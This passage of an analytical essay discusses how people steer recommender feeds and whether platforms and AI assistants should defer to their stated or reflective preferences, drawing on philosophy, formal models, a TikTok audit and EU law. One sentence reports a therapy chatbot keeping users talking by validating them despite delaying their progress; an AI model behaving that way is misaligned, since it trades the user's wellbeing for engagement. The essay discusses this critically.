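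The problem arises when the platform considers a new algorithm, such as the plan to show less toxic content, which it wrongly expected to reduce clicks. Suppose the toxic films are the 15 horror films that he likes and the 10 comedies that he doesn't. Under the new algorithm, he is better off clicking only on comedies. The platform then decides that he is a comedy fan and shows him mainly the 10 comedies he likes, and he clicks on nearly everything. The platform couldn't have predicted this because the old data didn't show which comedies he liked.

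A more detailed list of types doesn't solve this. Cen and colleagues prove that even if the list covers almost every possible way of behaving, the platform's forecast can be badly wrong for a new algorithm that barely differs from the old one. In the proof, a user is almost indifferent between two ways of behaving, one much more profitable for the platform than the other, and a tiny change to the algorithm makes him switch. This user is contrived, since he likes the platform's payoff to be either very high or very low. The result therefore shows that such failures are possible but is little evidence of how common they are. If users are naive, a platform with a sufficiently detailed list can forecast its returns very accurately, provided the new algorithm treats similar users similarly.

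Adding types can even do harm. Suppose another viewer likes 10 of the 20 horror films and only one comedy. By clicking on just the horror films he likes, he gets a feed of horror and enjoys half of it. The platform's horror type clicks on nearly every horror film, so it matches him poorly, but the other types match him even less well. Then the platform adds a type that clicks on films of both kinds but skips more of them. This type matches his behaviour better, so he now gets an even mixture of horror and comedy and enjoys less of it.

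To get his horror feed back, he would have to click on nearly every horror film, including the ones he dislikes, which would cancel out the benefit. He gives up steering and clicks on whatever he likes, which is now 11 films out of 40, or 27.5%, down from 50% before the change. This leaves him worse off, along with the platform, which earns money from the same clicks. He had relied on the platform misreading him in a way that suited him, and the new type took away that means of steering.

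A richer model can still help in some cases. If the platform had added a type that liked his 10 horror films and one comedy, and had given that type a matching feed, he could have stopped steering and had exactly what he wanted. But Cen and colleagues point out that a platform can't easily tell in advance whether a longer list of types will include people's naive behaviour. They are also doubtful about trying to infer each person's aims and predict how they would respond to any algorithm, because people vary so much and there are so many possible feeds. They would prefer that platforms give people less reason to steer.

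All these results assume that users know exactly how the platform works. Cen and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, but say that imperfect knowledge would only make the effects worse. That seems right for forecasting errors, because the platform would also have to guess what its users believed. But imperfect knowledge weakens the case that steering helps. A viewer who misunderstands the algorithm could ignore comedies he enjoys and end up with a worse feed, and the platform would get fewer clicks.

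A better-fitting model could harm the woman in the same way. Suppose her platform has one type for gossip viewers and one for documentary viewers, and puts her in the documentary type because she opens so few gossip clips. An engineer notices that some people rarely open these clips but watch for 10 minutes when they do. He adds a "reluctant gossip" type and gives it a feed of the clips that are hardest to resist. The new type fits her log better, so the platform moves her into it and her documentaries disappear. To get them back, she has to refuse even the two clips a week that she wanted, and the platform loses the 20 minutes she spent on them. Before giving the new type a feed, the engineer could have offered some of the people in it a clip that wouldn't affect their later recommendations, and asked them the next day whether they were glad they had watched it.

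## Weighing respect for autonomy against accuracy

If the engineer asks the woman and she says she wants documentaries, he could treat her answer as one more measurement to weigh against the ten-minute viewings, or he could believe her. Both might lead to the same feed, but some philosophers who study testimony think they are very different ways to treat a person.

### Taking someone at their word

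In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. People who tell us something take responsibility for its truth, and Moran argues that this gives us a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. In *The exchange of words*, a review of Moran's book of the same name, Faulkner (2021) illustrates this with a brain scan. If a speaker's words mattered only as signs of what he thinks, scanning his brain would be better. But a scan that shows he is sorry can't replace an apology, because he takes responsibility by apologising.

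Viewing records are a little like the scan. They may be a better measure of how strongly gossip holds the woman's attention than her own account. But when she says she wants documentaries, she is also deciding how to spend her evenings and asking the company to go along with her decision, and no measurement can do that for her. Brown cites Seaver's observation that recommender systems treat behaviour as more truthful than users' ratings. Sen thought that inferring people's preferences also required "introspection and discussion".

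In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt objects that a speaker's assurance may give us a practical reason to trust her without giving us any reason to think what she says is true. If so, the woman's word doesn't make it more likely that she will enjoy documentaries. A designer can accept this, because he has to decide both what to believe and what to show her, and a practical reason can settle the second.

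*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) draws a related distinction between two attitudes towards people. We usually treat others as participants in a relationship, so we can resent them, thank them and argue with them. But we can also take an "objective attitude" and see someone as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thinks we can only pretend to reason with a person we see wholly in this way. He accepts that we can take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, for instance as an aid to policy. An engineer with a million viewing records can hardly avoid it, but it becomes a problem if the company never takes any other attitude towards its viewers.

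### Whether a skip is a way of telling

The woman may not have told the company anything by skipping. Moran borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice a distinction between telling people something and letting them know it. In both cases, one person intends another to form a belief, but in telling, the speaker also intends the listener to form it by recognising that intention. The woman doesn't need anyone to recognise why she skips. If the system classified her as a bored viewer, it would still send her fewer clips, and she'd be content.

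American rules of evidence make a similar distinction. Open Casebook's *The Fifth Exception to the General Rule* explains that wordless conduct counts as a statement only if the person intends it as an assertion, as when a witness points to a suspect in a line-up. The woman intends her skip to have an effect, which isn't the same as intending it as an assertion.

In this respect, her skips are more like planted evidence. Petroff, in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, explains Moran's view with the example of a fingerprint left on a glass for someone to find. The fingerprint becomes suspect once we know it was left deliberately, whereas knowing that a statement is deliberate doesn't make it suspect. A skip resembles both, because once a designer learns it was deliberate, it is much weaker evidence of boredom but stronger evidence of the feed she wants.

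Petroff also argues, against Moran, that listeners often need evidence to recognise what a speaker is doing. If Mary comes in from a blizzard and remarks on the beautiful day, Bill knows from the weather that she is joking. The designer of a learning system has less evidence than Bill, so even a designer who wants to take people at their word has to find out whether they are steering the system.

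If the skips are only evidence, the designer is also responsible for what he concludes from them. Hinchman (2005) notes in *Telling As Inviting To Trust* that when someone merely influences the evidence available to us, we remain responsible for the belief we form. A company that misread the woman's skips couldn't fairly claim that she had told it so.

A like is closer to speech because the button has an agreed meaning, so a false like could be a lie. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated gave the app false information about that song, but an honest thumbs-down might have led it to recommend less of the punk they wanted. Similarly, a wedding guest might tick "vegetarian" because the form has no box for "no pork". The caterers would be wrong about his diet but would serve him a suitable meal. The participant who hoped to hide what they wanted from YouTube is a clearer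 case of deception.

### The case for deference

People's arrangements can deserve respect even if they haven't told anyone about them. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, mentions people who put the alarm clock across the room so they have to get up. If a flatmate moved the clock back to the bedside because the sleeper obviously enjoys staying in bed, the sleeper could reasonably be annoyed, even though he had never asked the flatmate for anything.

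The economist Schelling was interested in people who act as if two selves took turns being in charge, with one trying to frustrate what the other will want later. He knows he would watch the late film, so he asks for a hotel room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Suppose the hotel saw from its records that he always watched until two in the morning, and reconnected the set for him. The records would be accurate, but the habit they recorded would be the very reason he had asked. A company that corrects for the woman's skips uses her history in the same way.

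Schelling (1978) observes in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* that the wayward self needs only occasional control to spoil the other self's plans. Correction makes this worse, because it uses the woman's two lapses last week to work out how long she would have spent on the clips she refused.

She also has a strong claim to decide what she watches, since she bears most of the consequences and knows things that the company doesn't, such as how she feels after an hour of gossip. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI designed to help people flourish, asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define what flourishing is. When someone is watching alone at home, her claim seems much better than that of a company that earns money by the minute. (Other users' claims matter more when they share the system.)

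The company can defer to her without holding her to anything. Schelling notes that a "fat farm" in America can't legally keep a guest who asks to leave, even if he begged the staff in advance not to let him go. He saw this as a gap in the law, but he worried that the wrong self might bind the other first, and that employers or judges might push people into "voluntary" restrictions. These worries are much weaker with a feed that acts on skips, because the woman can still open a clip or search for gossip whenever she likes.

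Correcting for her skips could also insult her. Strawson points out that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt. Sometimes, as with deliberate rudeness, the attitude is most of the injury. A company that sends the woman gossip because it measures only watch time harms her by accident. If its engineers notice her effort at self-control and remove it from the data as a distortion, she has more reason to resent it, even if she loses only ten minutes. Doing this secretly is worse, because she can't object to a decision she doesn't know about.

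### The case for correction

Deferring to users' choices out of respect for them can also serve them badly. Some survey respondents, for example, chose a beard-cutting tutorial because they hoped to get more sport.

Some steering expresses a passing mood. A man whose girlfriend has just left him might skip every romantic comedy for a weekend. Schelling lists anger, infatuation and patriotic fervour among the states in which people do things they later regret. He distinguishes these states from ordinary changes of mood, such as being a warrior by day and a romantic by night, because neither of those moods rejects the other. The law guards against haste mainly by requiring delay, such as a second reading of a bill. A designer could similarly wait to see whether the skipping lasts before changing much of the feed.

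Compulsive restriction is a harder case. Bystanders usually sympathise with people trying to resist an appetite, but Schelling says that anorexia challenges this sympathy. Someone with anorexia might skip every cookery video and "like" every dieting one, with more discipline than the woman. Schelling reports a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one, because the other thinks only about the present. This would favour the woman over her impulses, but in someone with anorexia it might favour the illness.

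If someone with anorexia deliberately skips recipes, an estimate of what they would otherwise have clicked on wouldn't show what would help them, and a company can't diagnose anyone from a list of skipped recipes. The company has better reason to stop promoting dieting videos than to disregard the skips.

People can also regret getting what they aspired to. Schelling mentions people who might commit themselves to exercise or piano practice and find it boring, and smokers who are so likely to fail at quitting that they would do better to give in. Similarly, a man who steers sitcoms out of his feed may find that he has only made his evenings duller.

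Schelling also warns about bias, because he thinks about getting up only when he is already awake, and the self that would prefer to stay in bed has no say. Similarly, people who design feeds or write about them do so when they are not absorbed in watching. This should make them slightly less confident that the preferences people have on reflection are the right ones, though a company that earns money from viewing time is biased in the other direction.

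### Where respect and accuracy conflict

A designer often doesn't have to choose between respecting people and predicting them accurately, though these arguments can make it sound that way.

While the woman is steering, for example, treating her skips as real preferences also predicts her next click. A conflict can arise when her resolve weakens. If she opens seven clips in ten after eleven at night, a model that discounts her daytime skips will predict these late clicks better. But it will be less accurate about her judgement the next day, when she still rates documentaries higher, and that judgement is closer to what she cares about.

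A company considering a new algorithm may need to estimate how a user would behave without steering. It can use that estimate for planning without using it to choose her videos, which seems a fair use of Strawson's objective attitude. Making the estimate still carries some risk. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system for inferring people's motivations, lists being "perceived" by an AI among its risks. People who steer to hide something may object to the estimate itself.

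Respect and accuracy conflict more seriously when someone, like the man with the dull evenings, steers towards something he will later rate poorly. Deferring to him makes the feed a worse match for his later judgement. But even a reliable forecast of that judgement doesn't settle whether the company may override him. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs his crew not to burn the stump of his leg, though burning it will save his life. They hold him down and do it, and he later shows no sign of resenting it. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the crew afterwards, but he came to doubt that his thanks would prove them right. Similarly, if a company overrode a man's skips and he gave the new feed five stars, his rating wouldn't show that the company was entitled to override them.

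### A rule for uncertain cases

A designer often won't know whether someone endorses the preference behind their steering, and so can wrongly discount the skips of someone who does or wrongly defer to someone who doesn't. Schelling similarly describes the choice between a person's conflicting selves as a matter of how likely and how serious each error is.

Let p be the probability that the person endorses the preference. Suppose wrongly deferring carries a loss of 1 and wrongly discounting carries a loss of 3. The expected loss from discounting is 3p, and the expected loss from deferring is 1 − p. Deferring is better when 1 − p is less than 3p, that is, when p is more than 1/4.

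| Probability of endorsement | Expected cost of discounting | Expected cost of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | Discount |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Either |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.60 | Defer |
| 85% | 2.55 | 0.15 | Defer |

The rule can recommend deference even when most people don't endorse what they are steering towards. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% chance of endorsing it. If a designer defers to all of them, he will be wrong about roughly 60, for a total loss of 60. If he discounts all their skips, he will be wrong about only roughly 40, but the total loss will be 120 because each of these errors counts three times as much.

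Wrongly discounting people's choices may do more harm than wrongly deferring to them, partly because people can't easily undo it. If a feed wrongly defers to a man who skips sitcoms, he can start opening them again. But if it wrongly discounts the woman's skips, skipping more won't help, because the system discounts those skips too. Still, people don't always correct a feed when they could. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites evidence that they tend to follow recommendations closely, even random ones.

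A designer should defer to a person's steering when the probability that the person endorses it exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is the harm of wrongly discounting the steering divided by the harm of wrongly deferring to it. This ratio should vary with the case. With compulsive restriction, deferring may do more harm, and the person may be unable to reverse it. If wrongly deferring does four times as much harm as wrongly discounting, r is 1/4, and the designer should defer only when endorsement is more than 80% likely.

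Nobody can measure these harms precisely. Schelling doubts that he could weigh an hour of extreme pain against the rest of his life, and concludes that in such cases he is taking sides. A designer who picks a ratio between the harms is also partly taking sides, so the company should choose the ratio before working out which one would earn the most money.

The designer can often avoid guessing by asking. If the annoyance of being asked counts as a loss of 0.2 and the answer is reliable, asking is the best option whenever discounting and deferring both have an expected loss above 0.2. With the original 3-to-1 ratio, that is true for every probability from about 7% to 80%.

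### Whether autonomy has a price

Some people will object to the whole calculation because it treats autonomy as one consideration to trade off against others. If a friend says she has given up drinking, we don't estimate how much she would enjoy a glass of wine before deciding whether to respect her decision.

The rule compares two ways of being wrong about what the woman wants, not her autonomy with her enjoyment. If the designer is certain that she endorses her preference, p is 1, and the expected loss from deferring is zero however much she would have enjoyed the gossip. He can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because the feed has to show her something next.

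This answers only part of the objection. Under the rule, a designer discounts everyone's skips when p is 20%, even though one person in five meant them. Someone who thinks of autonomy as a right could say that a company shouldn't risk violating it when it could ask people. The friend who gives up drinking has already said what they want, which is why calculating whether they mean it seems so offensive. The rule is therefore best kept for interpreting behaviour that people haven't explained. Once someone who understands the facts and is thinking clearly says what she wants, the designer should do as she asks.

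### When an earlier self binds a later one

Even a clear statement can go out of date. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks her to revoke the document.

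Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse the smoker's later pleas because addiction clouds his judgment. The Russian's judgment is clear, and most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him.

But Parfit thinks that personal identity consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. On this view, the wife might reasonably believe that the young man she married no longer exists, and that his middle-aged successor can't release her from a promise she made to someone else.

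Something similar could happen with a feed. A woman of 25 might skip all celebrity news and tell the company never to show her any, even if she starts clicking on it. At 45, she might calmly say that she finds it harmless fun. The company would then have to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her current view.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds an inconsistency in Parfit's example. If people can bind only their present selves, the young Russian had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. Beck adds that the years would have changed the wife too, and that the husband keeps many of his memories and traits, so he may keep some right to release her.

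Beck's first objection is enough to settle the case of the feed. The company should listen to the woman of 45 whether or not she is the same person as the woman of 25. If she is, she can change her mind, and if she isn't, the younger woman had no authority over her feed. The Russian's case is harder, partly because his wife made a promise and the peasants stand to lose their land. The feed case has neither complication, unless the company promised to keep the restriction in place.

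The company doesn't always have to do what a user asks in the moment. A woman who is ten minutes into a clip and wants another is more like a smoker with a craving than someone whose values have changed. A short delay can help to distinguish the two. The company could remove an old restriction only if she still wants it gone a few days later. It could also give old skips less weight as the years pass, so that her recommendations don't keep reflecting preferences she no longer has.

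### Correcting a mistake or overruling an aim

Some corrections don't override anyone. Strawson divides the excuses people make for one another into two groups. People who say "He didn't know" excuse a particular injury but still treat the man as a responsible adult, while people who say "That's purely compulsive behaviour" suggest that we should stop treating him as one, at least for now.

Correcting for a user's mistaken belief about the algorithm is like accepting the first kind of excuse. The man who watches a beard-cutting tutorial is trying to get sport, so the company does what he wants if it sends him sport. If it sends the woman gossip because it thinks her skips don't reflect who she really is, it treats her in the second way and overrules her aim.

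But a company could describe almost any disagreement as a factual mistake. An engineer might say the woman wrongly believes gossip is a waste of her time. One test is whether she would behave differently if she knew the facts. Suppose she thinks the clips are all about film stars, when most are about people in her home town. If she starts opening them once she finds out, she was skipping them because of a mistake. If she still skips them, the company would be overruling her by showing them anyway.

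The test requires someone to tell her. If engineers only guess how she would react and adjust her feed to match, they are managing her again. *Behavior Latticing* warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements behind them, and suggests letting people edit the actions its system proposes. A company could likewise tell the man that beard-cutting tutorials won't bring him any sport, and ask whether he would like some.

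## Giving people a direct way to say what they want

The man who wanted sport sat through a beard-cutting tutorial because he thought that was how to ask for it. A list of topics to tick would have spared him the tutorial. A control like this is a direct channel, a way for people to tell the learner what they want without changing what they watch. The woman who skips gossip could use one too, instead of giving up clips she would enjoy.

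### What a refusal costs

We can use Shirali's model to see when that sacrifice is worth making. In the model, people decide whether to open an item by reflection and how long to stay by impulse. The reward from the more tempting item is r(a), and the reward from the better one is r(b). For the woman, r(a) is 4 and r(b) is 5. She gets nothing from an item she refuses.

If she opens everything, an algorithm that maximises viewing time keeps sending her clips, and she gets 4 each time. Whether she can change this without giving anything up depends partly on what other users do. If she can't shift the algorithm's default alone, it offers her a clip first, and she has to refuse it to show that she is different. In the model, one refusal is enough to get her documentaries from then on, because people who like gossip best never refuse a clip.

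Over T interactions, she therefore earns T × r(a) by never refusing, or (T − 1) × r(b) by refusing once. The two are equal when

T = r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) = 5 / (5 − 4) = 5

Refusing benefits her only if she looks more than 5 interactions ahead. If the feed needed five refusals to adjust, as in the earlier example, she would have to look more than 25 ahead.

Shirali reaches the same threshold without a fixed cut-off. In his version, each interaction matters to the user γ times as much as the one before. Her horizon is the sum of these weights, 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and her horizon is 5.

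### Adding a button

Shirali then gives the user a button to signal disinterest. Pressing it carries a penalty, c, for the bother of an extra click. She can now show the algorithm what kind of user she is without refusing every clip.

She still has to refuse more than 60% of clips, as before, because otherwise clips would bring the algorithm more viewing time even if it predicted her tastes perfectly. So her best plan is to press the button and open just under 40% of the clips. If pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.1, the first interaction is then worth about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 to her instead of nothing. Setting 1.5 + 5(T − 1) equal to 4T gives a threshold of 3.5 interactions.

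Shirali's general formula for the threshold is

[r(b) − (r(a) × α(a)/α(b) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a))

where α(a)/α(b) is the time she spends on the better item divided by the time she spends on the tempting one, here 4/10. With her numbers this is [5 − (1.6 − 0.1)] / 1 = 3.5. A button that cost her 1.6 would bring the threshold back to 5, so an awkward enough button is useless.

The threshold also depends heavily on how close the two rewards are:

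| Her rating of clips (documentaries stay at 5) | Threshold without a button | Threshold with a button costing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 4.9 | 50 | 31.4 |

Steering is hardest to justify when the tempting clip is nearly as good as the better one. Each tempting clip then does little harm, but someone who never steers accepts that small loss for as long as she uses the feed.

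The button helps only modestly because the algorithm in the model still optimizes for viewing time. It treats her press as information about who she is, not as a request. Suppose instead that the company did as she asked. She could open the first clip, enjoy it, press the button and get documentaries from then on. The same arithmetic, 3.9 + 5(T − 1) = 4T, gives a threshold of 1.1, so anyone who thought even two items ahead would press it. Most of the gain comes from the company's willingness to act on the button rather than from the button itself.

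These numbers depend on strong assumptions. There are only two kinds of item, the woman knows exactly what each is worth to her, and the algorithm has full information about how every type of user behaves. She also has perfect control over what she opens, though the real woman slips twice a week. A refused item is worth nothing in the model. If she would read a novel she rates at 3 instead, refusing loses her only 1 point, and the threshold without a button falls from 5 to 2.

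### Removing the reason to steer

A company could respond to steering by looking for a signal that people don't yet control. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues imagine Facebook noticing that people choose their likes strategically and tracking how fast they scroll instead. Once users find out, they scroll strategically too and trust the company less.

Cen and colleagues would rather make steering unnecessary. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it meets two conditions:

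1. In the long run, a user does at least as well by behaving naively as by steering.
2. A user who behaves naively gets a long-run payoff of at least κ.

The second condition is there because a bad feed can satisfy the first. If YouTube recommended only videos that everyone hated, nobody would gain by steering, because the best response would be to ignore every video.

The woman's feed fails the first condition, because she does better by steering. A feed that ranked videos by her next-day ratings would give her documentaries worth 5 without any effort from her, so it would be trustworthy for her at any κ up to 5. It might not be trustworthy for someone else, because the definition applies to a particular user.

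Cen and colleagues trace distrust to several causes. The platform may have no type that fits the user, as with the horror fan who also liked some comedies. The user may have moods or needs that the platform can't detect, as when someone shops for a wedding one week and for everyday clothes the next. Or the algorithm may respond too strongly to a single click and recommend too many similar items.

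Two proposed remedies reduce what people gain by steering, rather than making steering harder. One is to let people choose among several algorithms whenever they use the platform. A shopper knows she's looking for a wedding outfit, so her choice is more reliable than the platform's guess, and she can ignore an algorithm that doesn't suit her. The other is to let people give feedback that takes little effort and has a real effect. The platform would also learn from repeated complaints that its list of user types leaves someone out.

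They point out that a platform may have no reason to do any of this, for instance if it profits from steering and its users are unlikely to leave. The woman's platform may be in that position, since it makes money by the minute.

### Whether people choose the better algorithm

Cen and colleagues say that having a choice of algorithms guarantees users at least as good a result as having only one. That is true only if people can tell which algorithm serves them better, which Schleef (2026) tested in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*.

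He analysed data from 284 Americans who repeatedly chose from lists of ten lotteries, each with some chance of paying $10, $5 or nothing. He had first measured how much risk each person liked. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much that person should value them. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, and saw them labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

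The biased algorithm harmed them, because the lotteries they chose from its lists were worth 57 cents less to them on average, allowing for their taste for risk. They also seem to have noticed a problem, since they took its top recommendation only 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the better algorithm.

Schleef then gave each person a dollar and a slider that set the chance of getting each algorithm for ten more choices. Leaving the slider in the middle was free and gave an even chance of either. Each percentage point of extra probability cost 2 cents. On average, people paid 14 cents towards the better algorithm, but the amount they paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that offering a choice may not be enough to protect consumers.

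The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. By design, the better algorithm was never worth its price in money. Perfect calculators who cared only about winnings would all have left the slider alone and paid nothing, so their payments would also have been unrelated to their gains. The 14 cents shows that, on average, people favored the better algorithm even when doing so cost them money. Letting people choose an algorithm at no charge would better test whether they can pick the right one.

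Schleef argues that choosing should be harder on a real platform, where products differ in many more ways than lotteries do. It may be easier for the woman, though, because she can see whether a feed is full of gossip and doesn't have to infer a hidden bias from twenty gambles. But if she can change algorithms at any moment, she may switch to the gossip feed on impulse when she's tired, even though she wanted to make that choice on reflection. A platform could let her set a default that takes a day to change.

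### What TikTok's button does

TikTok has had a "Not Interested" button for years, and the audit in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* measured its effect. One test account watched every cooking video that appeared. After 200 videos, cooking made up 44.5% of its feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that had skipped everything. The researchers then replayed the first account's viewing history to TikTok's servers from new accounts, so that they could make several accounts with the same history behave differently.

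In a first test on cooking, skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos. The button cut it to 4.75%, even though the accounts using the button watched each cooking video before pressing it. Nothing in an algorithm like the one in Shirali's model would have made it stop sending cooking videos to someone who watched all of them. TikTok's system evidently gives the button some weight of its own, so a person in the woman's position might not have to give up a clip to make their preference known.

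The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of three topics. After another 200 videos, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching. The researchers counted a "relapse" when such an account saw significantly more of the topic than one that had kept signalling.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
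| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect therefore lasted longer, though not reliably. In an interview with Northeastern Global News (2026), Levi Kaplan, one of the researchers, advised people to use the button rather than swipe past. His colleague Piotr Sapiezynski hoped regulators would investigate whether TikTok was breaking European consumer law.

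A relapse isn't always a fault. These accounts watched every video on the topic that came up, and a person who did that might have changed her mind, or she might have given in to the habit she pressed the button to escape. The audit can't show how TikTok treats a smaller lapse, such as the woman's two clips a week. A company that saw her viewing contradict an earlier request could ask her whether the request still stood before bringing the gossip back.

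The button may also work less well for real users than it did for the test accounts. The accounts pressed it on every relevant video, which few people would have the patience to do, especially as TikTok puts it behind a long press or inside the "Share" menu. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, report that TikTok users kept seeing unwanted content despite trying to get rid of it. Someone who presses "Not Interested" probably expects to see no more videos of that kind. The audit's researchers see no contradiction between the two findings, since a large drop can still fall short of what people expect.

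But the accounts didn't replace the old interest with a new one. The woman would be watching documentaries, which would give the feed something else to show her.

### Controls on offer and European law

The large platforms have added other controls. TikTok lets people block keywords and reset their feeds, and in 2025 it announced sliders for seeing more or less of broad topics such as travel and sport. In December 2025 Instagram announced Your Algorithm, a tool that shows people the topics it has inferred they like in short videos and lets them add or remove some. In February 2026 its sister app, Threads, announced that people could write a post beginning "Dear Algo" to say what they wanted, and that their feed would adjust for three days. X has a feed of posts from accounts the user follows as well as a recommended feed, and Bluesky, a smaller network, lets people subscribe to feeds that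 others have built.

These differ in how precisely they would let the woman say what she wants. A slider for "entertainment" might remove comedy along with gossip. Typing "less celebrity gossip, but keep the clips about my home town" would be closer to what she means, if the system interpreted it correctly. Three days would hardly be long enough for someone trying to change a habit.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some platforms to give users a choice about how content is recommended to them. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them easily from the part of the screen where the recommendations appear. Article 38 applies to the largest platforms and search engines,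 with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour.

An option without profiling removes the reason to steer, because nothing the woman does affects what she sees next. But it meets only the first of Cen and colleagues' conditions. If the platform fills the feed with whatever is most popular, she may get gossip all evening with no way to object. A feed of accounts she follows would serve her better, since she could follow documentary makers.

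Article 27 does more to help people who steer their feeds based on a mistaken idea of what affects them. If TikTok explained in plain terms what affects his feed, the man could stop watching beard-cutting tutorials. However, neither article requires a platform to provide a button like "Not Interested", or to make sure that one works.

### Telling an assistant

People can tell a conversational assistant what they want in ordinary words, so they have less need to hint. But what they want on reflection can still conflict with what they choose on impulse. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Someone might want to be challenged but still spend longer with a version that agrees with them.

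OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a revision in October 2026, says that models need to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. It treats an instruction as usually the clearest signal of what someone values, which makes it very strong evidence but leaves room for other evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want.

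A direct way to say what they want could help people whose requests conflict with an earlier aim. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to learn Spanish, and a month later asks it to translate an email to his landlord. Given his earlier aim, he might like to try it himself, but the email might also be an urgent one about a burst pipe. The assistant would be overruling him if it withheld the translation for the sake of his Spanish, but it could respect his request by translating the email and offering to go through the grammar.

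In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI had already argued that models shouldn't choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good.

Anthropic addresses the Spanish learner's problem more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It says that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion.

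This is close to an endorsed preference, and it has the same difficulty. The model has to predict what the man would endorse, and its prediction can be wrong or presumptuous. Anthropic's example relies on what people have said about their aims, which is a much safer basis for prediction than how long they stay in a conversation.

Both documents describe what the companies intend, which isn't evidence of how their models behave. They may also give little guidance in the cases where it's most needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already support the answers in many of OpenAI's new examples, so the examples don't show a model what to do in a difficult case. It's easy to decide how to help someone with a burst pipe, but hard to decide how to help a man who asks for a translation every day for a year and says each time that he'll start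 learning next week.

### How stated wishes can mislead

Even sincere people may not mean exactly what they say. The woman *is* interested in gossip, which is why she has a problem with it. If she presses "Not Interested" and the company takes her literally, she loses the occasional clip she'd like to keep. A button marked "fewer of these" would suit her better.

People also ask for things they then don't use, like the film customers who ordered serious dramas and never watched them. If the woman asked for documentaries and opened none for two weeks, the company would have good reason to ask her again. It shouldn't decide without asking that she had wanted gossip all along, because the documentaries it chose may have been dull.

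An audience makes this worse. The man who "liked" philosophy lectures for his colleagues to see would have the same reason to ask for more philosophy in a "Dear Algo" post on Threads, because those posts are public.

People may also exaggerate if they don't trust the control. Suppose gossip makes up 40% of the woman's feed and she wants 20%. She has learned that the feed makes only half of any cut she asks for, so she asks for no gossip at all and gets the 20% she wanted. Her request is as strategic as her skips were. If engineers later fix the control so that it does what people ask, the gossip will disappear from her feed. Cen and colleagues' first condition therefore applies to buttons and sliders as well as to clicks. People have no reason to exaggerate if an honest answer gets them at least as good a feed.

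Many people will never say what they want. The TikTok audit cites evidence that few people adopt controls that are awkward or ineffective. Someone who has never opened the settings menu hasn't agreed to the default, and her skips may be the only evidence of what she wants. The company can make it easier for her to say. After she skips several clips of a kind she used to watch, it could ask on screen, much as the *Compass* browser extension does, whether she wants fewer of them, and let her answer "yes", "no" or "just not now".

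## When many people steer the same system

So far the woman's skips have affected only her own feed. But if she shares a television with housemates, they get her documentaries too. Companies also usually train one model on everybody's behaviour, so her skips can change what strangers see.

A shared learner is a system whose estimates for one person depend on data from others, or that gives several people the same output. One reason to defer to the woman was that she bore most of the consequences herself. With a shared learner she doesn't, so a designer may not know whether to act on her preference even when certain that she endorses it.

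### Changing what everyone sees first

In the model by Shirali, the algorithm doesn't know at the start of a session what sort of viewer it has, so it opens with whatever should bring the most viewing time from users as a whole. Suppose that people who open a clip stay for 10 minutes and people who open a documentary stay for 4. Everyone opens documentaries, but a share s of users refuses all clips. Opening with a clip then brings an average of 10(1 − s) minutes. A short-sighted algorithm, which considers only the first item, will open with clips as long as

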